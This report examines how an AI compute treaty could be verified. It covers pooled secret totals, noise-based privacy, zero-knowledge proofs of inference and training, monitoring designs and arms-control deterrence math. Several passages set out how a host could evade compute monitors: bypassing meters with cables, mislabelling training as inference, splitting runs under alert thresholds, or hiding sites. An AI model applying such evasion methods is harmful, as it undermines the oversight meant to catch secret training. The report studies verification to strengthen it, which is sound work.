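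Boston has measured its pay gap in a similar way since the mid-2010s, using software from Boston University. Employers working with the Boston Women's Workforce Council add random numbers to their payroll figures. They send the masked figures to the university's server and the random numbers, encrypted, to the council. Subtracting the sum of the random numbers from the sum of the masked figures gives the total payroll for each category of worker without revealing any individual employer's data.

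The method would help detect a run that several companies split to stay under their alert thresholds. The companies could compute only whether the sum of their unexplained computing exceeds the limit, which takes more messages but reveals a single bit.

Computing a total from secret shares protects companies poorly when there are few of them. If only two take part, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With three, any two that cooperate can find the third's, and if one publishes its usage, each of the others can work out the remaining figure. The companies' own government could also order them to hand over their shares. A treaty may not need to prevent this, since the figures have to stay secret mainly from the rival country.

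The Boston employers volunteered and had little to gain by lying, but a company in a treaty system might enter a false figure under orders. Additive commitments help a little. The companies commit to their figures beforehand and then open only the national total, which the inspector checks against the product of the commitments. This prevents a company from giving one figure to the sum and another to its auditor, but a company that gives both the same false figure would still pass.

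*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration of a related method by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The parties could inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organizations. The method relied on protected areas in the chips instead of splitting the data into shares. Harack thinks this technology is probably good enough to begin verifying commercial AI, but warns against assuming that it could protect state secrets from a country such as the United States or China.

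### Why added noise fits badly

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, adding random noise so that the published tables would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person had filled in a form. The parameter ε limits how much those probabilities can differ, and a smaller ε means more noise.

A host could propose to add noise to its monthly total in the same way, so that the report would look much the same with or without any one training run. The definition then requires, for every set A of possible reports,

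P(report in A | run) ≤ e^ε × P(report in A | no run).

Now let A be the reports that set off the inspector's alarm. The probability on the left is the detection probability, and the one on the right is the false alarm rate, so

detection probability ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate.

With ε = 1 and a 1% false alarm rate, the inspector detects the run at most about 2.7% of the time (2.718 × 1%). No statistical test can do better, because the inequality holds for every set of reports an inspector might choose.

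| ε | Highest possible detection probability at a 1% false alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |

To allow 95% detection, ε would have to be at least 4.55. Some reports could then be 95 times as likely with the run as without it, which leaves the host little protection. Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee. If the host sends 12 monthly reports during a year-long run, each with ε = 1, the overall guarantee is only ε = 12, which puts almost no limit on detection.

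An inspector needs to find a single non-compliant run, whereas a census statistician has no use for any one person's record. Noise in compute reports should therefore hide only compliant activity.

The host could add just enough noise to its reported total to hide one ordinary job of, say, 10^23 FLOP. At ε = 1, Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.16% of the example facility's monthly output, which is negligible beside a 2% meter error. A secret run doing 10^25 FLOP a month is as large as 100 such jobs, so its guarantee is only ε = 100 and the inspector can still see it. But the host gains little, because a rival can still tell a busy site from a half-empty one. Hiding that difference would take noise comparable to the site's whole output, which would also hide the secret run.

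A range proof avoids this trade-off. It checks the exact total against the limit and gives the same result for every compliant site, and a site over the limit can't produce the proof.

### Consistent records can still be false

None of these proofs can detect a reading that was wrong when it was recorded. If a cable bypasses the meter on rack 2 and the meter records 9,000 chip-hours instead of 19,000, the commitments still multiply correctly, the range proof still holds, and an opened record still matches its seal. That match shows only that the reading hasn't changed since the meter recorded it.

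Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the same weakness in training records. If only the host makes the commitments, it can invent a consistent set for computation that never happened. As part of their solution, the auditor picks random samples from the sealed training data, and the host must run a full training step on them and prove that it did so correctly. This ties the declared procedure to real hardware, but only at the start of the run.

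The auditor would also have an independent source of evidence, preferably an auditor-owned tap on the network cables. A tap records traffic between servers but not between chips within one server, so it would miss some of the work. With cryptography, the auditor has to trust only a few physical devices, but those still need the guarded enclosures and inspections of an information barrier.

### What proofs cost now

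A proof about a sum takes little computation because it involves only a few numbers. Showing that a large AI model ran as claimed means proving billions of multiplications, which until recently was far too slow to be practical.

The best evidence of the current cost is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open source on November 2, 2026. The company's security research team built it with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss technical university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare. A model provider commits to the weights once, then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to a reply to show that the committed model produced it.

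Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters.

| Measure | FlashProve's result |
| --- | --- |
| Speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.8 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
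| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Computing time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says that FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, while an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours with the same model.

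Proving inference takes 72 times the computing of running it, so the example facility could not prove all of its inference. Serving customers takes about a third of its output, and proving every reply would need some 2.4 million more chips. The facility could prove a random sample instead. Fifty-nine proofs of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about nine minutes and total 1.1 gigabytes. Cankaya already treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for his guarded auditing rooms if they mature, and figures like these make the idea more realistic for inference.

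FlashProve is a prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which can give different answers from the version a company normally runs. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and according to Infobae, Anthropic has warned that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but doesn't promise that the code matches the proof exactly.

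In *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, Solberg (2026) adds that by default FlashProve checks only one token per proof, the model's most likely next one. It doesn't check the random choices that chatbots usually make between likely words, and a truncated reply passes as a complete one. Sable checks whole replies, including these choices, at 41 to 50 times the cost of running its own whole-number model, or about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so for now it suits only models with public weights.

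For compute reporting, the more important limit is that FlashProve proves which model produced a reply, not how much computing a site did. A host could attach a valid proof to every reply from its chatbot while a tenth of its chips trained a secret model. It could also list one genuine reply a thousand times as separate work, unless the inspector checked for duplicates. The proofs could help show that a declared inference job was real without rerunning it on a secured computer, but the inspector would still need meters to measure the amount of computing.

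Proofs about training would be more useful for the reference agreement, but they are much further off. Earlier work put the overhead of proving a whole training run at about 500,000 times the cost of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to add only about 2% to 10% to the developer's costs by proving random samples of the sealed record. When the auditor picks a step, the developer would rerun it on its own chips, and the proof would cover only selected multiplications. Most of the added cost would come from making the training exactly repeatable.

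They have not built the system, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The design covers conventional dense models but excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centers, all of which matter to leading developers. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the stage of training that computes how to adjust the weights. Nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a model with even a million parameters, and if it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

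## What states gain in secrecy and what inspectors lose in detection

The table compares five designs that cover most of the ways a treaty could combine meters, alerts, sealed devices and proofs. It shows what a rival would learn from each, and whether each would catch four ways of breaking the reference agreement, which requires hosts to declare any training run above 10^26 FLOP. In an undeclared run, the host trains secretly on chips whose use it hasn't explained. In a mislabelled run, it declares the training as something else, such as answering users. A host might also disable a sensor, or train at a site hidden from the inspector. The alert and the barrier are assumed to use an on-site device that subtracts the declared uses from the measured total.

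| Design | What a rival learns | Undeclared run at a known site | Mislabelled run | Disabled sensor | Hidden site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-chip telemetry | Start, size and end of each run; failures; pace of research | Caught within days | Often caught, because training and inference leave different patterns | Caught quickly, because the other chips keep reporting | Missed |
| Facility totals | Surge capacity, trends, and anything a rival can work out by subtraction | Caught after the month ends, if it uses about 8% of the site's output | Missed | Caught only if the total looks implausible | Missed |
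| Ranges | Rough level of activity, and moves between bands | Caught only if it is very large | Missed | Usually missed | Missed |
| Alerts only | That the site is within the limit, apart from false alarms | Same as facility totals | Missed | Caught if the signed messages stop, missed if a cable bypasses the meter | Missed |
| Barrier with sampled checks | One verdict, unless the device leaks | Same as facility totals | Probably caught within a few dozen checks | Same as alerts, with a better chance if separate sensors disagree | Missed |

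Ranges are the worst bargain for this agreement. A rival learns more from them than from an alert, and the inspector catches less.

The inspector loses most when a facility total replaces per-chip telemetry, because the inspector can't tell training from inference using a total. Sampled checks restore that ability without sending more data, as long as both sides trust the guarded room where the checks happen. The inspector loses less when alerts replace totals. The same undeclared runs are still caught, but the inspector no longer knows how large a discrepancy is and can't add up figures from several sites.

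None of the designs would detect a hidden site, so sending less data doesn't make one harder to find. Human sources are more likely to reveal one. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and that builders, maintenance staff and suppliers of chips and power would also know about a secret data center. They suggest that the host regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspector guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the host couldn't tell who had talked. Staff could also use a jointly supervised computer to check the host's declarations about their own work. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether any of this would work against a state that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

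### Do states refuse monitoring because it exposes them?

The case for minimal reporting depends on three claims: states refuse monitoring that exposes too much, sending less data makes monitoring acceptable to them, and the remaining data still deters cheating.

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) gives the fullest argument for the claim about refusal. It models one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. Monitoring has to detect cheating often enough that the arming state prefers to comply, which sets a minimum detection probability. There is also a maximum, because greater access reveals more, and the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal.

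A deal is possible only if the lowest chance of detection the inspector will accept is no higher than the highest the host will allow. Suppose the inspector needs a 40% chance of detecting a secret run, but any monitoring that gives more than 25% would also show the inspector how to cripple the host's computing in a war. Then no level of monitoring is acceptable to both. Data minimization tries to raise the 25% limit by removing information a rival could exploit without making detection less likely.

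Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In the early 1930s, Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A host with outdated chips or half-empty halls could oppose reporting for a similar reason. The great powers still limited battleships without inspections, because the ships took years to build in yards that spies could watch.

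Some sceptics think that monitoring is a secondary problem. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to making an agreement before anyone works out how to enforce it. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve.

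In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states with opposing aims can still agree because both save the cost of an arms race. Trachtenberg's objection is much stronger if one side expects to win the race. Reporting less data would not persuade that side to give its rival warning.

States have also accepted very intrusive monitoring. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why nuclear plants were easier to open to inspection than other sites. They compare 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration).

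Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and that are also widely used fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where inspectors need close access to detect a violation but that access reveals too much. Cyber weapons and drones are in the dead zone, and satellites have been there since about 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

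Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities and monitor the effects of that behaviour, although states could then respond only after harm had occurred.

The reference agreement covers every large training run, so the inspector needn't know whether a run is military. But the inspector still has to distinguish training from inference, and the host may use the same chips for commercial products and intelligence work. The history of comparable technologies isn't encouraging. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data. They say most of what they left out would be in the dead zone and that no international agreement limits it. They add that states had little to gain from limiting such things, which may not be true of AI chips.

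The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos and its space rockets were on well-known launch pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. States could try to bring about a similar change in AI by confining large training runs to designated sites.

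### Does sending less data make monitoring acceptable?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles, after cutting back what inspectors would see. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own plants either.

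In the second round, according to Coe and Vaynman, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production site. A sensor there would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

The sensor was only part of the monitoring, though. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A compute monitor that sends one bit a month would also need people to install, guard and repair it, and those people would see more than the device reports. Data minimization limits what the monitor sends much more than it limits the presence of people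 at the site.

The Soviet change of mind also had other causes. Coe and Vaynman attribute it largely to political leaders concluding that the military was resisting inspections to hide waste and incompetence. The decision depended on how dangerous the leaders believed inspections to be. A well-designed device might change that belief, but new leaders or better relations might change it more.

Coe and Vaynman also consider a third party that monitors a state and reveals only whether the state complies. In principle this removes the conflict between transparency and security, but both sides have to trust the third party, and the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN teams that inspected Iraq. An information barrier replaces the third party with a machine, which can't have political sympathies, but a hidden backdoor in it would do as much damage as a spy on the team.

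The benefit of sending less data would also differ between hosts. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to expose fewer secrets in a country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already covers them, and more where the army or the security services run them. A cloud company that already publishes its capacity would gain little from replacing totals with alerts. A military laboratory could gain a lot, but it would still have to reveal its location.

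### How much detection deters cheating

Coe and Vaynman conclude that monitoring never has to be perfect, because a state that benefits from a deal has something to lose. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much detection is enough. Suppose a secret run brings the host a gain G if nobody notices, and a loss L if the inspector catches it in time to deny the gain. With detection probability p, the host's average return from cheating is

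(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is better when this is negative, which happens when

p > G ÷ (G + L).

If the loss is four times the gain, a detection probability just above 20% is enough.

This makes an inspector's job much easier. Suppose a secret run uses a tenth of the example facility's output and the false alarm rate is 1%. To detect the run in a single month with 95% probability, the error in the monthly figure must be no more than about 2.5%. If a 20% chance of detection is enough, the error can be as high as 6.7%. A host could then keep server meters out of its halls without much weakening its rival's ability to deter cheating.

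Nobody can measure how much a state would gain from cheating or lose from being caught. If the two are equal, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, it has to exceed 90%. A government that believes one secret model could bring lasting dominance will want near-perfect monitoring of its rival, and minimal reporting can't provide that.

The terms of an agreement also affect how much monitoring it needs. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred. Similarly, an agreement that allows large training runs if the host declares them should need less monitoring than one that forbids them.

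False alarms raise the requirement. Suppose the inspector's side punishes every alert, and an honest host sets one off with probability f. The host then loses f × L on average by complying, and the condition becomes

p > (G + f × L) ÷ (G + L).

With L at four times G and f at 1%, p must exceed 20.8%, hardly more than before. Over a year of monthly tests, however, an honest site has about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm, so p over the year would have to exceed 29%. The parties can avoid this increase by not treating an alert as proof of a violation.

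### When detection comes too late

The 20% figure assumes that a host loses its gain if the inspector catches it. That is no longer true once a training run has finished, because the host can copy the model onto a few drives. If the host keeps the gain and also suffers the loss, the condition becomes p > G ÷ L, the rule Cankaya uses for sampled checks. With a loss four times the gain, p has to exceed 25%.

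A larger problem is that the loss may shrink. Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state can demand better terms because a conflict with it has become more dangerous, and the same could be true of a state with a much better model. If the loss falls to twice the gain, p has to exceed 50%. If the loss is no larger than the gain, even certain detection won't deter the host.

Coe and Vaynman's own condition includes the speed of arming. They assume that the cost of a secret effort is small. Leaving it out, a deal holds when

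λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λ × T ÷ S,

where λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds within one period, τ is the chance that the inspector detects it in that period, T is how much better off the host would be armed than punished, and S is what the two sides save by having a deal. Suppose T is four times S. If the effort has a 5% chance of succeeding in each period, the inspector needs a 16% chance of detecting it. If it has a 20% chance, the inspector needs 75%.

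Battleships took years to build, so λ was very small and slow intelligence was enough. A site five times as powerful as the example facility can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a week. Daily alerts would give the inspector several chances to catch the run, but would also cause many more false alarms.

Coe and Vaynman's formula also rests on their assumption that everyone learns of the new weapon at once, because its owner wants to use it in bargaining. This is optimistic, since a state could instead use a secret model quietly, for research or hacking, and the inspector might not learn of it for a long time.

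Late warning still has some value. Suppose the inspector's country has an equally powerful data center and starts its own run when the monthly report arrives on day 30. Assuming its researchers know how to train a comparable model, it will have one on day 37, 30 days after the cheat. Whether that lead is worth much is a judgment about G.

Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing beyond whether the host is complying, a deal is always possible, however fast one side can arm and however slowly the other responds. If the host cheats, the inspector's side knows at once and is no worse off than without a deal. This argument depends on instant detection, which monthly reports do not provide.

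### What should happen after an alert

Most alerts will be false if violations are rare, so the inspector needs a way to find out more. A treaty could keep routine data to a minimum and give the inspector a right to additional information when there is cause. That right could grow in four steps:

1. Clarification. The host explains the alert within a few days. It might say that a meter failed, or that a new type of chip was more efficient than the agreed conversion rate. The inspector learns the reason and little else.
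2. Opened records. The host opens a random sample of its sealed records from the flagged month, in a guarded room that releases only a verdict.
3. Managed access. Inspectors visit the site, but the host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit where they go. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such measures when one state demands an inspection of another.
4. Inspection. Inspectors choose which rooms, cables and meters to examine, and interview staff.

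Fifty compliant sites can be expected to produce about six false alerts a year. If clarification settled four out of five of these, about one case a year would go further. Honest hosts would then only occasionally have to disclose more, instead of sending detailed data all the time. However, an inspector who gets to see more after each alert has a reason to want more alerts, so the parties should fix the threshold and the rules for each step in advance.

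Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to handle unclear results. Inspectors could repeat a computation whose result differs sharply from the record, since hardware occasionally makes errors. The heat checks and technical help that Baker and colleagues propose for facility totals could also clear up some alerts. The agreement could define a host's refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and the other side could presume that the host is hiding a substantive one. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation works this way. They also want several parties to approve any penalty that the monitoring equipment can carry out, such as shutting down chips.

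Treating a refusal as proof of guilt is risky, as Iraq showed. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The most disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that both protected him and was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence of weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion. A refusal should therefore carry a penalty, such as a suspension of benefits under the deal, but should not count as proof.

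Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari worry about cases in which nobody asks for an inspection. Formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected state has a powerful ally, because another government has to make the accusation. They propose a network that would monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud services and telemetry that companies volunteer, and automatically trigger an inspection when compute readings were unusual. Inspectors would also make routine visits to the largest sites and visits requested by governments.

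The proposal for automatic triggers came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that used a database of 33 arms control treaties. In those treaties, inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom the parties sent to each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues designed the proposal for a treaty with many members and a new inspectorate, but automatic triggers could be at least as useful between two rivals, where the host's representatives in a joint secretariat could otherwise block every visit. The proposal does not specify how sensitive the triggers should be, and every false alarm could bring an unnecessary visit.

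Follow-up also takes time. Suppose clarification takes 5 days, opening records 10 and arranging access another 14, for a total of 29. At the site five times as powerful as the example facility, a secret run that began on the first day of the month would finish by day 7, but inspectors would not arrive until day 59, or day 31 if an alert had gone out on day 2. Faster reporting helps only if follow-up is faster too. The agreement could also require the host to stop all unexplained work and preserve its records as soon as an alert fires.

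### Proposals that ask for more openness

Under the most ambitious plans, the agreement would do more than give warning. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban larger training runs outright.

Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would jointly regulate advanced AI. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the July release, the two countries would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

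*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Astral Codex Ten's defence of the plan, lists its main rules. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. Any data center that trains AI would enter basic facts, including the size of its training runs, in a public database. Someone would also have to be able to prove that the data center was running the code it claimed to run. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

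The register would reveal less new information than it may seem to, because the reference agreement already requires hosts to declare their largest runs to their rival. It would add smaller runs and show everything to every other country. The power to halt chips would be a greater risk, since a rival could use it in a crisis.

Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies but barely affect most other people. The comparison is a reasonable response to the fear of domestic surveillance, but it doesn't address a defence ministry's worry about what a rival would learn.

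Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports even more openness, because developers could then learn which kinds of research are dangerous and stop doing them. Advocates of minimal reporting want to protect a host's secrecy so that it will sign a treaty, while supporters of full transparency see secrecy about AI research as part of the danger. The two groups could therefore want different treaties even if they agreed on every figure about meters.

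Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24. The paper has both Chinese and Western authors, which makes it harder for either side to dismiss as the other's design. They argue that verification could widen cooperation on risks that cross borders, and they describe three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Compute meters would presumably fall under infrastructure and range proofs under proof. The mechanisms vary in maturity, they write, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will require more research, testing, and contact with public authorities and companies. This is compatible with starting with a small system and adopting a more demanding one later.

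### Three inspections or seven

Governments have no formula for deciding how much doubt to accept. In the 1963 test ban talks, the two sides disagreed about it, with Khrushchev offering three inspections a year and Washington wanting seven. According to War on the Rocks, inspections gave some assurance that an underground tremor was an earthquake, but they also gave the inspectors a chance to spy.

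A made-up example shows why more seismographs would not have settled the dispute. Suppose the instruments left 35 tremors a year unexplained, and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit. If one were a secret Soviet test, seven inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it, and three would have an 8.6% chance. By the deterrence formula, seven would be about enough if the loss from being caught were four times the gain from an undetected test, while three would be enough only if the loss were about eleven times the gain.

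If a useful weapons programme needed five secret tests a year, seven inspections would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of them and three would have a 38% chance, so even Khrushchev's offer of three would have been a substantial deterrent. The choice between three and seven therefore depended on how many tests a cheating state would need and how much it would gain from them, and officials could disagree about both even with the same seismic records.

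A compute treaty would face a similar choice over how many site visits to allow. With about six false alerts a year across 50 sites, a quota of seven visits would normally cover them all. A quota of three would cover only about half, and a host planning to cheat could wait until the inspectors had used it up.
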